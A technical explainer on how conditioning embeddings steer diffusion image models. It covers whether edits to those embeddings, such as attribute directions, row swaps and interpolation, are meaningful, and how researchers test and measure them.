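# What conditioning embeddings control in diffusion models, and whether edits to them are meaningful

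## What a conditioning signal is and how it enters a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by starting with random noise and removing it a little at a time. Most diffusion models in everyday use also take a second input, called the conditioning signal or condition, which determines what the image will show. It may be a sentence, a class label such as "golden retriever", a body pose or another image. A separate part of the system first converts it into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector) or a table with one such list for each piece of a text.

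Since an embedding is only numbers, anyone who runs the model can alter it before it reaches the image network. Researchers do this to age a face, for example, or to make a car look more expensive. Some of the results are striking, but an edit may age a face on one attempt and change its sex on the next, or it may change the furniture along with the face. How the numbers enter the model partly determines which visual features they control, and whether a person can name, predict and isolate the effects of altering them.

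### From noise to image

Training starts from real images and spoils them. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, write the spoiled image at step $t$ as

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same size, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a constant that shrinks as $t$ rises, so that at the last of their 1,000 steps almost nothing of the picture is left. The network that undoes the damage is the denoiser. It receives $x_t$, the step number $t$ and the condition $c$, and returns an estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$. Training adjusts its weights to make the squared error $\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$ small on average, over many images, steps and draws of noise.

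Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. The denoiser estimates the noise, the sampling program subtracts part of that estimate, and the cycle repeats. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 25 to 1,000 repetitions. Some newer models mix image and noise along a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, and are, strictly speaking, "rectified flow" models. *ConceptAttention* (2025) calls them diffusion models for convenience, and the condition has the same role in both.

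Thousands of training photographs might have the caption "a dog on a beach", and a denoiser has to learn both what they have in common and how they vary to keep its average error low over all of them. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues, it learns a conditional distribution $p(z\mid y)$, the spread of images $z$ that go with a condition $y$. The noise then determines which image from that spread is produced. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) formulates Stable Diffusion 3 with a differential equation that carries each noise sample to an image, so the same noise with the same condition gives the same picture every time. Other samplers draw fresh noise at each step, so the image depends on the whole series of draws, which a random seed fixes.

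A single image is therefore weak evidence of what a condition does. If someone edits the embedding and also draws new noise, the dog may be larger because of either change. Paired generation avoids this ambiguity by generating two images from the same noise, one with the edit and one without. The two may still not look alike. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Concept Sliders* that changing the prompt often alters the whole structure of an image, because the output is sensitive to the combination of prompt and seed.

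### One prompt through Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an old model, but it is simple enough to follow from end to end. Its tokenizer splits the prompt "a man riding a bicycle", an example from *STEDiff* (2026), into tokens, which here are the five words. It puts a start marker before them and an end marker after them, then adds 70 padding tokens (further copies of the end marker) to bring the sequence to 77. A longer prompt can use up to 75 tokens, and the tokenizer discards any beyond that, as *Testing chatbots on the creation of encoders for audio conditioned image generation* (2025) explains.

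The text encoder, a 12-layer network, then turns the 77 tokens into 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers in all. These vectors are the token embeddings. The vector for "bicycle" carries information from the words before it as well as the word itself. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the vectors for padding tokens also carry information about the prompt.

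The encoder is half of CLIP, a pair of networks trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images to produce matching vectors for an image and its caption. CLIP's training concentrates on the vector at the end marker, but Stable Diffusion uses the whole table. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) warns that, as a result, the denoiser may depend on vectors that nobody explicitly trained to carry meaning. Any meaning a study finds in a row of the table is therefore partly a by-product of CLIP's training and partly a result of how the denoiser learned to use that row.

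The denoiser in this model is a U-Net, a convolutional network that works at several resolutions. It operates on a compressed version of the image, not on pixels. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, an autoencoder reduces each side of the image by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers per position, so a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid with one forty-eighth as many numbers. Generation starts from noise on that grid. The denoiser takes in the table of token embeddings at every step, and after the last step the autoencoder's decoder turns the grid into pixels.

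### Three routes into the denoiser

Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes in its table through cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues built into the U-Net. Let $z$ be a table with one row per image position and $c$ the table of token embeddings. In the notation of Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a cross-attention layer adds to the image representation

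$$\Delta z=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(zW_Q)(cW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)c\,W_V W_O .$$

The $W$s are matrices of learned weights, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each image position has a query, $zW_Q$, and each token has a key, $cW_K$, and a value, $cW_V$. The better a query matches a key, the higher the score. The softmax turns the scores at each position into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of the values. Bae and colleagues distinguish these weights, which determine where in the image a token has influence, from the value path, $W_VW_O$, which determines what the token contributes there.

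The formula implies that editing one word can affect others. Suppose someone adds a vector $\alpha\Delta$ to the row for "man". The row's contribution through the value path changes by $\alpha\Delta W_VW_O$, in proportion to the strength $\alpha$. But the key is computed from the same row, so the score for "man" also shifts at every image position. The weights at each position must add up to one, so any weight "man" gains reduces the weight on "riding", "bicycle" and the padding. Doubling $\alpha$ therefore may not double the effect, and the bicycle may change even though its row is unchanged.

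Adaptive layer normalization (AdaLN) works from a single vector instead of a table. Peebles and Xie used it in their diffusion transformer (DiT), which replaces the U-Net with a transformer and generates images from class labels. The label becomes one vector, the step number becomes another, and their sum $c$ sets the scale and shift of the activations $h$ inside every block of the network. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) gives the operation as

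$$\mathrm{AdaLN}(h\mid c)=(1+\gamma(c))\odot\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)+\beta(c).$$

LayerNorm gives the activations a standard mean and spread, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A small network in each block computes the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ from $c$. It usually also computes a third factor, which controls how much the block adds to the running result.

Every image position gets the same scale and shift. Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, contrast this with the U-Net, where the condition enters at several spatial scales and can act locally. In the transformer, an edit to a class vector (1,152 numbers in the ImageNet models they examine) acts on the whole image at once, and it can have a local effect only because the activations differ between positions. For class labels, Peebles and Xie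 found that their best AdaLN variant produced better images than cross-attention in the same transformer, using 118.6 billion operations per pass instead of 137.6 billion.

A sentence holds more than a class label, though. Esser and colleagues observe that a single pooled vector, one that sums up the whole prompt, keeps only coarse information about the text. For Stable Diffusion 3 they designed joint attention, in which the image rows and the text rows form one sequence and every row can take information from every other:

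$$\begin{bmatrix}\Delta z\\ \Delta c\end{bmatrix}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=\begin{bmatrix}zW_Q^{\text{img}}\\ cW_Q^{\text{txt}}\end{bmatrix},$$

with $K$ and $V$ stacked in the same way. Image and text keep separate weight matrices and meet only in the attention operation. *ResDiT* (2025) describes Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models as part of a general move from U-Nets to transformers, and FLUX uses joint attention too.

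The important difference from cross-attention is the $\Delta c$ on the left. *Padding Tone* (2025) explains that cross-attention leaves the text vectors unchanged throughout, while joint attention lets text and image update each other. So in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an edited row for "man" reaches the last layer of the denoiser unchanged. In FLUX, the edit is only a starting value, which later blocks overwrite with information from the image and the other words.

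These newer models also combine routes. Stable Diffusion 3 uses the token table and also feeds a pooled text vector into its scale-and-shift mechanism. According to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025), FLUX.1 takes one pooled vector from CLIP and up to 512 token vectors from T5, an encoder trained only on text. Editing a T5 row without updating the CLIP vector therefore gives the model two conflicting conditions.

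### Classifier-free guidance

One more operation comes between condition and image. Ho and Salimans, in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), dropped the condition at random during training, so that one network learned to denoise both with it and without it. At generation time the sampler runs both versions and exaggerates the difference. In the form that Peebles and Xie use,

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)+s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\bigr],$$

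where $\varnothing$ stands for "no condition" (in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the table for an empty prompt) and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s=1$ the formula gives back ordinary sampling, and larger values push the image harder towards the condition. A common setting is 7.5. For edits the consequence is simple arithmetic. Changing $c$ to $c'$ changes the guided estimate by $s\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c')-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)]$, so at 7.5 the sampler magnifies the immediate effect of an edit seven and a half times, the unwanted part as much as the wanted part. An edit of "strength 2" at one guidance scale is a different edit at another.

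### What people do to an embedding

Write $e$ for the table of token embeddings and $e_j$ for one row. The literature contains five kinds of edit.

- Replace a row with a row from another prompt. *Padding Tone* does this with "clean pads", rows from a prompt that consists of padding and nothing else, to find out what the original rows contributed.
- Remove a row, so that the denoiser works from the others alone. Setting the row to zero does not quite achieve this under cross-attention. A zero key still scores zero, the softmax gives a zero score a positive weight, and the empty row goes on drawing weight away from the rest. A true removal has to take the row out of the softmax.
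- Rescale a row, $e_j\to s\,e_j$, to strengthen or weaken a word.
- Add an edit direction, $e_j\to e_j+\alpha\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a vector that stands for one attribute and $\alpha$ is the strength.
- Interpolate between two embeddings, $(1-\lambda)\,e_A+\lambda\,e_B$, moving $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

These edits are closely related algebraically. Interpolation adds the direction $e_B-e_A$ at strength $\lambda$, and rescaling adds a multiple of the row to itself. The fourth kind differs because the same $\Delta$ is also expected to work on prompts that were not used to find it.

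All five can produce tables that no prompt would produce. The vocabulary of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 encoder has 49,408 entries, according to ferrotorch's *sd-v1-5-clip-text-encoder*, a published copy of it. A prompt has 75 places to fill, so there are about $10^{352}$ possible prompts. Because that number is finite and the encoder gives each prompt one table, the possible tables are separate points in a continuous space of 59,136 dimensions. A small step away from one of them will almost always reach a table that no prompt produces. An edit can also combine rows in a way the encoder might never do. Writing "old" in front of "man" changes the row for "man" and the rows after it, whereas editing only the "man" row leaves the later rows as they were.

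The denoiser was trained only on embeddings of real captions, so nothing guarantees that it will behave sensibly on other embeddings, though in practice it often does. *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (2024) took single images with their captions and used an optimiser to find the change to the caption's embedding that best reproduced each image. Interpolating from the original embedding to the altered one moved the picture steadily towards the target. For large changes, however, the picture sometimes stayed much the same for a while and then changed abruptly, which the paper calls "phase changes". The embedding space seems to be smooth near real prompts but not everywhere.

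### When an edit counts as meaningful

Let $G(e,\epsilon)$ be the image a model generates from embedding $e$ and noise $\epsilon$. An edit $\Delta$ to $e$ is meaningful if it meets four conditions.

1. People who compare $G(e+\alpha\Delta,\epsilon)$ with $G(e,\epsilon)$ can name what changed.
2. The change grows with the strength $\alpha$, over some usable range and without sudden jumps. (A replacement has no strength, so testing it means interpolating towards the new row.)
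3. The same $\Delta$ has the same effect with other noise samples and other prompts.
4. Other attributes stay as they were.

Each of these needs a measure and a control before anyone can test it, and an edit can do well on some while failing others. For example, *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* starts from a prompt for a photo of a woman on the sofa in her flat and adds an age direction only to the row for "woman". The woman ages gradually, and the change is easy to recognize as age. Directions of this sort also work in other prompts. But the sofa and the plants on the shelves change too. This is entanglement, in which an edit aimed at one attribute also changes others. Withholding the edit for the first few denoising steps, when the layout of the picture forms, removes much of it.

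Whether the changed sofa is a fault depends on what the user wanted. Older people's flats may well look different in the training photographs, and a model that has learned $p(z\mid y)$ properly should reproduce the difference. The new sofa is therefore realistic if the user asked for a new picture of an older woman. But if the user wanted to see this woman thirty years on, it is an off-target change, meaning any change other than the one the edit was meant to make. The fourth condition counts such changes as faults, so it is stricter than fidelity to the training data.

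Changes of race or gender are harder to excuse as realism. Gandikota and colleagues tested three ways of ageing a person on 2,500 images each, mainly with the model Stable Diffusion XL. Prompt-to-Prompt, which inserts the word "old" and manipulates the cross-attention, changed the person's apparent race or gender in 33% of images. Adding together the noise estimates for "picture of person" and "old person" did so in 38%. Their own method, a small learned adjustment to the denoiser's weights known as a slider, did so in only 10%. It also moved the images furthest towards "old" on an automatic score, so a weaker edit does not explain the lower figure. When they left out the part of the training that protects other attributes, the figure rose to 36%. None of the three methods edits an embedding vector, so the percentages don't directly measure the effects of edit directions, but they do show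 how closely age was tied to race and gender in a 2023 model.

Sliders still need checking. *VIBE* (2026), an image editor that follows written instructions, used separate sliders for attributes such as surprise and age to make before-and-after pairs of training pictures. It ran an age and gender estimator on the results and required gender to stay the same for every slider. For sliders that targeted something other than age, it allowed apparent age to change by at most three years.

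## How to test which visual features a condition controls

An age estimator can check an ageing edit, but it doesn't help researchers find which part of an embedding controls age. To find that part, they inspect the denoiser's attention maps, replace or remove rows of the embedding, add a direction to it at increasing strengths, or compute gradients from the image back to the embedding. The attention maps take little extra computation because the denoiser already produces them, but they are the weakest evidence of control.

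### Attention maps

Plotting the cross-attention weight that each image position gives to "bicycle" produces a heat map of where the denoiser takes information from that token. One image yields many of these maps, because each layer runs several attention operations in parallel (its "heads") and repeats them at every denoising step.

*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) used cross-attention maps to keep an image's composition when the prompt changes. The method records the maps during a run with the original prompt and imposes them on a run with the new one, while the values still come from the new prompt. The content changes but the layout stays, which suggests that the attention weights control layout and the values control content.

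In the same year Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, turned the maps into a way of attributing parts of a picture to words. Their method, DAAM, enlarges every map for word $k$ to the size of the image and adds them all up:

$$D_k[x,y]=\sum_{i,j,\ell}\tilde F^{(i)}_{t_j,k,\ell}[x,y],$$

where $\tilde F$ is the enlarged map from head $\ell$ of layer $i$ at step $t_j$. For a hard outline, DAAM keeps the positions where $D_k$ reaches some fraction of its maximum, and 40% worked best. Tang and colleagues generated 100 images from ordinary captions with Stable Diffusion 2.0, outlined the objects by hand and measured the overlap, meaning the area that both outlines cover divided by the area that either covers. DAAM averaged 64.8%. Marking the whole image would have scored 20.4%, and Mask R-CNN, a network trained on hand-drawn outlines, scored 82.9%. With the nouns in the captions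 swapped at random, DAAM still reached 60.8%.

Words like "running" and "blue" have no outline to compare with a map, so Tang and colleagues had three people rate each map for a wider range of words. They excluded words that any rater found too abstract. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives were rated close to "good", and those for numerals and adverbs nearer to "fair". They claim only that such maps are plausible. DAAM is still a common reference point for newer tools. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) follows the maps step by step instead of adding them up, and *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) selects attention heads instead of averaging all of them.

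A word's map can accurately show where an object is without showing that the word caused it to appear. *BiasMap* (2025) uses a technique that can draw a map for any word, including words that were never in the prompt and so cannot have caused anything in the picture. *Seg4Diff* (2025) added noise to real photographs and gave Stable Diffusion 3 the names of the objects in them. The maps from one layer outlined the objects with an overlap of 89.2% on a standard test set, even though the objects were already in the photographs. When the prompt contained only padding, the maps of single padding tokens also covered whole objects or parts of them. A map can therefore mean that the network has matched a word to something already in the image.

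The amount of attention a token receives is also a poor measure of its importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews evidence from language models, where very different attention patterns could give identical predictions and removing the most-attended tokens often had little effect. In a similar test on images, reported in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) suppressed the most-attended token at each denoising step of Stable Diffusion 3, over 553 prompts. The images matched their prompts as well as before, but they changed about six times as much as when Wu and Summa masked the same number of tokens at random. The most-attended token evidently affects the image but carries little of what the prompt asks for, or at least little that an automatic score of text-image match can detect.

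*Seg4Diff* also interferes with attention one layer at a time. After the softmax, it blurs each image position's weights along the sequence of text tokens, replacing each weight with roughly the average of itself and its two neighbours on either side. The total attention to the text stays the same, but the weights no longer distinguish neighbouring words. In most layers of Stable Diffusion 3 this did minor damage, but in layer 9 it produced images that had little to do with the prompt. Layer 9 also had the most accurate maps and unusually strong text values. It stands out in Stable Diffusion 3.5 too, and layers 12 and 17 of FLUX.1 similarly have strong text values and accurate maps.

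So the maps were a good guide to which layers had a causal effect, but Wu and Summa found them a poor guide to which tokens did in the same model. The blur affects all the words at once, so it shows where the text enters the image but not which word controls which feature.

An attention map is best used as a source of guesses to test. Tang and colleagues noticed that the map for "rusty", in a prompt about a rusty shovel in a clean shed, spread far beyond the shovel. They then changed the adjective while holding the attention maps fixed to keep the layout. The shed turned grey with "metallic" and wooden with "wooden". Changing the word showed that the adjective affects the shed, which the map had only suggested.

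They did not take that second step for another of their findings. In prompts for two objects, such as a giraffe and a zebra, both objects appeared in 72 to 78% of images when the two words' maps overlapped little, but in only 10 to 36% when they overlapped a lot. The overlap may cause the failure, but it could also be a result of it, because when an image contains only one animal, both words have only that animal to match.

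### Replacing and removing parts of the embedding

A more direct test changes the embedding and regenerates the image from the same noise. For example, in the prompts "a red car" and "a blue car", the row for "car" in each table may already contain information about the colour from the word before it. The test replaces the "car" row in the red prompt's table with the one from the blue prompt and leaves the "red" row unchanged. If the car comes out blue, the noun's row controls the colour. If it stays red, the adjective's row (or something later, such as the padding) has more influence. A two-coloured car would suggest that several rows affect the colour. Such swaps can also help locate where two attributes become mixed.

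A row is necessary for a feature if removing the row makes the feature disappear, and sufficient if inserting it into another prompt makes the feature appear, at least in that prompt. A row can pass either test and fail the other. For example, if several rows hold copies of the same attribute, removing any one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who only removed rows one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

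Another test is to cut the connection between a token and the image at a single attention head. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) did this for words that describe how objects are arranged. Cutting the connection at one head reduced the share of images with the right arrangement from 67% to 33%, while the same cut at other heads had negligible effects. For words that name an object's shape, a different head mattered most, and cutting the connection there lowered accuracy from 90% to 76%. The spatial result is strong because it is specific to one head, whereas a general disturbance of the model would have shown up at other heads too. Most images still had the right shape after the cut, so the shape information must also have reached the image some other way.

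The weakness of all these tests is that the result can depend on the replacement row. A row of zeros, a padding row and a row from another prompt are different interventions, and each can disturb the denoiser simply by being out of place. A useful control is to swap in the same word's row from a prompt with the same meaning, such as "one red car" for "a red car". Any change in the image is then an effect of swapping itself. In models with joint attention, it also matters where the swap is made, because successive blocks modify the text rows. A swap at the input tests what the encoder supplied, while a swap halfway through the denoiser tests the row as the earlier blocks have modified it.

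### Adding a direction at rising strengths

Replacement is all or nothing. To find out whether an attribute changes by degrees, researchers add a direction and vary its strength. A careful test goes like this:

1. Fix the direction $\Delta$, for example by subtracting the embedding of "a young person" from that of "an old person".
2. Choose prompts and noise samples that played no part in finding it.
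3. For each of them, generate the image at strength 0 and at a series of other strengths, such as −2, −1, 1 and 2, from the same noise.
4. Measure the target attribute and everything else at every strength.
5. Repeat with control directions of the same length.

If the person ages steadily in nearly all the series, then $\Delta$ is sufficient to control age in prompts like these. This doesn't show that the model uses $\Delta$ when it processes the word "old", because adding a vector may change the image through a mechanism that no real prompt activates.

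A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the direction or the row may be wrong, or the rest of the set-up may resist the change. In *Latent Space Disentanglement in Diffusion Transformers Enables Precise Zero-shot Semantic Editing*, Shuai, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested moving only the text embedding in newer transformer models. Judging the images by eye, they found that this worked for smiles, age and wrinkles but failed for size, shape, colour and lighting. Moving the noisy image along with the text embedding worked for all of them. The colour failure may be due to the editing method rather than to weak control by the text embedding. The method starts from an existing picture and takes it only 75% of the way to noise, so traces of the old colour may remain and work against the edit. The same direction might succeed when generating from pure noise, which has no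 such traces.

### Gradients from the image back to the embedding

Instead of trying directions one by one, a researcher can compute which direction would do the most. This requires a score $s$ that turns an image into one number, such as an age estimator's output. Every operation between the embedding and the score is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the gradient

$$g=\nabla_e\, s\bigl(G(e,\epsilon)\bigr),\qquad s\bigl(G(e+\alpha\Delta,\epsilon)\bigr)\approx s\bigl(G(e,\epsilon)\bigr)+\alpha\,\langle g,\Delta\rangle .$$

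The gradient $g$ has one entry for each number in the embedding. The score is most sensitive to the rows with large entries. For any small edit $\Delta$, the product $\langle g,\Delta\rangle$ predicts the change in the score before the edited image is generated.

Tang and colleagues rejected gradients for DAAM as intractable because they wanted a score for every pixel, and each pixel needs its own backward pass through all the denoising steps. A single score per image needs only one backward pass, but that pass still goes through every step, so some methods work with one denoising step at a time.

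The approximation holds only for small $\alpha$, and a gradient from one noise sample may not suit another. Following the gradient may also raise an age estimator's output by adding a faint texture that the estimator responds to as it would to wrinkles, but that no person would notice. Gradient directions, including those from the ELROND method, are therefore only candidates and need the same paired test at rising strengths as any other direction.

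### What DreamReader brings together

Most of these tests began as separate code for particular models, which makes their results hard to compare. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) puts several of them into one open-source toolkit with four workflows. "Localization" scales, zeroes or corrupts parts of a model and ranks them by their effect on the image. "Steering" adds learned directions at chosen places, strengths and steps. "Stitching" trains a small network to translate one model's activations into another's, so that directions found in the first can be tested in the second. The fourth workflow trains sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned features, and then edits those features. The toolkit logs the model version, random seeds and exact intervention for each run.

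The toolkit can intervene in the text encoder, but many of its other intervention points are inside the denoiser. Results from those points are about how the denoiser uses the condition, not what the embedding contains. The toolkit does not yet support FLUX-type models.

CLIP scores can be a poor measure of whether an edit worked. Prakash and colleagues trained an intervention to add spectacles to people and characters in SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. For the prompt "a photo of Jack Sparrow", they report that the intervention worked best in the last part of the U-Net. But that version had the lowest CLIP score, 0.246 against 0.321 for the unedited image, because the score compared the image with a prompt that didn't mention spectacles.

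### The measures

| Measure | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | CLIP's vector for an image with its vector for a text, by the cosine of the angle between them | Rises with anything CLIP associates with the text |
| LPIPS | The activations that two images produce in a trained vision network (0 means identical) | Counts wanted and unwanted changes alike |
| DreamSim | Two images, using vision networks adjusted to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike | Builds partly on CLIP |
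| Face-identity similarity | A face-recognition network's vectors for two faces | Can fall when the same person ages |
| Vision-language model rating | Two images, through a written question to a model such as GPT-4 | Depends on the wording, and may favour "yes" |
| Human study | Whatever the researchers ask people to compare | Slow, and sensitive to the question |

CLIP can also compare two images with each other, and papers often write CLIP-T for the text version and CLIP-I for the image version.

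Shuai and colleagues used GPT-4 as a rater, showing it pairs of images at consecutive edit strengths and asking whether the second reflected a gradual change of the edited feature. They asked five times per sample and reported the percentage of "yes" answers. Repeating the question measures how consistent GPT-4 is, but not how accurate. Adding pairs in reverse order and pairs of identical images would help check accuracy, because a good rater should answer "no" to both.

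Similarity to "old person" alone is a poor measure of ageing, because it also rises when the picture simply becomes a clearer picture of a person. The bidirectional CLIP score subtracts that part:

$$B(I)=\cos(I,\text{"old person"})-\cos(I,\text{"young person"}),$$

where each cosine is between CLIP's vectors for the image and the phrase. The target change is $B$ for the edited image minus $B$ for the original. Plotting it against a measure of total change, such as LPIPS, gives one point for each strength and one curve for each edit. The better edit has the lower curve, since it achieves the same ageing with less disturbance. No useful edit can stay at zero, because a face cannot age without changing.

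### A worked example

Suppose edits A and B both age the same set of portraits, with their strengths set so that the average target change is equal. The numbers here are invented, and the CLIP similarities are multiplied by 100.

| Invented average | Original | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "old person" | 24.0 | 26.5 | 27.5 |
| Similarity to "young person" | 25.0 | 23.5 | 24.5 |
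| Bidirectional score | −1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Target change | | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| LPIPS, whole image | 0 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| LPIPS, background only | 0 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Face-identity similarity to original | 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

The two edits are equal after the subtraction. B raises "old person" by 3.5 and A raises it by 2.5, but B is also one point higher than A on "young person", perhaps because it moves the camera closer to the face. Without the subtraction, that extra point would make B look like the stronger edit.

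On the plot, A is at (4.0, 0.16) and B is directly above it at (4.0, 0.39). The other rows show that B's extra change replaced much of the background and probably the person as well. Some loss of identity is legitimate, since a face-recognition network may also give a low similarity to two real photographs of one person taken thirty years apart. A set of such photographs would show how much loss to expect. If their similarity averaged 0.70, A would have changed the face about as much as real aging does, and B would have produced a different person.

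It is tempting to combine both axes into one number. Shuai and colleagues did so with a "semantic disentanglement metric". They add noise to a photograph and reconstruct it twice, once with a prompt that states the attribute correctly and once with the attribute reversed. If $a$ is the distance from the original to the correct reconstruction and $d$ the distance to the reversed one, the metric is

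$$\text{SDE}=\frac{a}{d}+d ,$$

and lower is better. The first term rewards an edit that does something, and the second penalizes changing too much. However, for a given $a$ the metric is lowest at $d=\sqrt a$, whatever the change consists of. An edit that was supposed to add glasses and added a beard would get the same score if the distance were the same. The formula also adds a ratio to a distance, so the balance between the terms depends on the units of the distance. Keeping the measures separate is clumsier but more informative.

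### Common traps

Scoring a CLIP-based edit with CLIP is an easy mistake to make. Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes its text embeddings from CLIP, so the edit direction may be the difference between CLIP's vectors for "old person" and "young person", and the bidirectional score uses the same two phrases. If CLIP associates old people with faded photographs, the direction may fade the picture, and the score will count the fading as age. The test is only partly circular, because the edit has to pass through the denoiser and change the image, but it cannot expose an error that the direction and the score share. Human raters or an age estimator trained on other data can expose such an error. A milder version of the problem affects ratings by language models. For example, Shuai and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write the image descriptions their edits depend on and to judge the results.

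Choosing strengths by eye can make almost any method look good. In the invented example, halving the strength of B might bring its LPIPS down to 0.18, close to A's, but with a target change of only 1.5. Side by side, the two edits would look equally clean, and a reader might not notice that B had barely aged the faces. Reporting full curves or comparing edits at equal target change avoids this problem. Hand-picked portraits show only that an edit can work, so a random sample is needed to show how often it does.

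Names are unreliable when researchers find a direction first and label it afterward. A researcher who extracts a hundred directions from an embedding and looks at the images will find a few that seem to mean "elegance" or "autumn", even if none does. A correct name has to predict how the direction changes new images. To test this, one group can name the direction from one set of images, and a second group, which has seen only the name, can try to pick out the edited image in new pairs. If the second group does no better than chance, the name is wrong, though the direction may still have an effect.

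Finally, any large enough change to an embedding will change the image, so an edit should be compared with random edits of the same length. The usual method is to draw many random vectors $r$, rescale each to $\lVert\Delta\rVert\, r/\lVert r\rVert$, and add each one separately to the same rows, at the same strength and with the same noise. If random vectors as long as edit B moved the age score by less than 1 in either direction but gave an average LPIPS of 0.35, B's ageing effect would be specific to B, while most of its damage to the background would be typical of any change that large. Wu and Summa's random masking serves the same purpose, providing the baseline needed to judge whether the changes in their images were large.

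A random vector is a weak control, though. In 768 dimensions, its cosine with any given direction is typically about 0.04, so adding it will rarely affect age or any other nameable attribute. A stricter control is a direction for another attribute, such as "indoors" minus "outdoors", rescaled to the length of the age direction. If adding that also makes people look older, the supposed age direction is less specific than it seemed.

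## First view: attributes are directions that can be added to a text embedding

In the simplest account of how embeddings represent meaning, each attribute has its own direction. Adding an age vector to the row for "man" should then make him look older, with a greater effect at higher strengths. The same vector should work just as well on the row for "woman" or "firefighter". The idea comes from word embeddings, which give each word a single vector. In some of them, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

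Adding attribute directions to text embeddings works surprisingly well in diffusion models. A single vector can gradually age a face across many prompts and several models. How cleanly it does so depends on how the vector was found, which row of the embedding it is added to, and how much it is scaled.

### Changing the prompt partway through generation

Some of the early evidence came from an experiment that edited the whole table at once. *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the prompts "a photo of person" and "a photo of person with smile", using the same starting noise and a sampler that adds no further noise. With the second prompt's embedding at every step, the person smiled but was someone else. Switching from the first embedding to the second after 30% of the steps added the smile and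 kept the same person.

Next they replaced the switch with a blend. If $c^{(0)}$ is the neutral embedding and $c^{(1)}$ the one with the attribute, the denoiser receives at step $t$

$$c_t=(1-\lambda_t)\,c^{(0)}+\lambda_t\,c^{(1)}.$$

This is interpolation with a separate strength for each step. An optimizer adjusted the 50 strengths, but not the denoiser, to bring the image closer to the attribute, as measured by CLIP, while limiting the visible change.

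The blend handled painting styles, building materials, weather, facial expressions and a person's apparent age. Blending strengths found on one image also worked on others. It failed on small things such as hats, earrings, hair colour and cake toppings, where it also changed the person's identity or the style of the cake. Crowd workers compared its results on 20 photographs of faces and 20 of churches with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the model for every edit. They preferred the blend on nearly every criterion for six of the eight attributes.

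So the difference between two prompts' embeddings contains enough information to change one attribute and little else, if it is applied at the right time. But the edit changed every row of the embedding, so the experiment could not show which rows mattered. Rephrasing the attribute as "person smiling" or "person, smiling" made hardly any difference, but the edit failed when Wu and colleagues took the neutral prompt from an automatic captioning program. They suspect the long caption left the attribute with too little influence.

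### Four requirements for editing a single row

*Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions*, which Baumann, Krause and colleagues released in 2024 and published at the CVPR conference in 2025, makes the stronger claim that changing the noun's row is enough. For that to work, the embedding space has to meet four requirements:

1. The denoiser can interpret embeddings that no prompt produces.
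2. A change to one row mostly affects the thing that the row names, and a user can tell which row that is.
3. Near the rows of real words, the space is roughly flat and behaves alike around similar words. A fixed vector then has the same gradual effect on "man" and "woman", and several vectors can be combined by adding them.
4. Someone can find the vectors in practice.

Earlier methods had already met the first requirement by showing that the denoiser can use embeddings the encoder did not produce. To represent a new object, they optimize an embedding until the model reproduces photographs of that object.

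The evidence for the second comes from the experiment that fitted a change in the embedding to a single image. Baumann and colleagues kept only the part of the fitted change on one subject's row, such as "car" or "bird". That subject still became more like the target image, and its surroundings changed very little. Even a random change to the row for "woman", in a prompt about a woman with her dog, mainly altered the woman. The localization therefore seems to come from the choice of row rather than the vector added to it.

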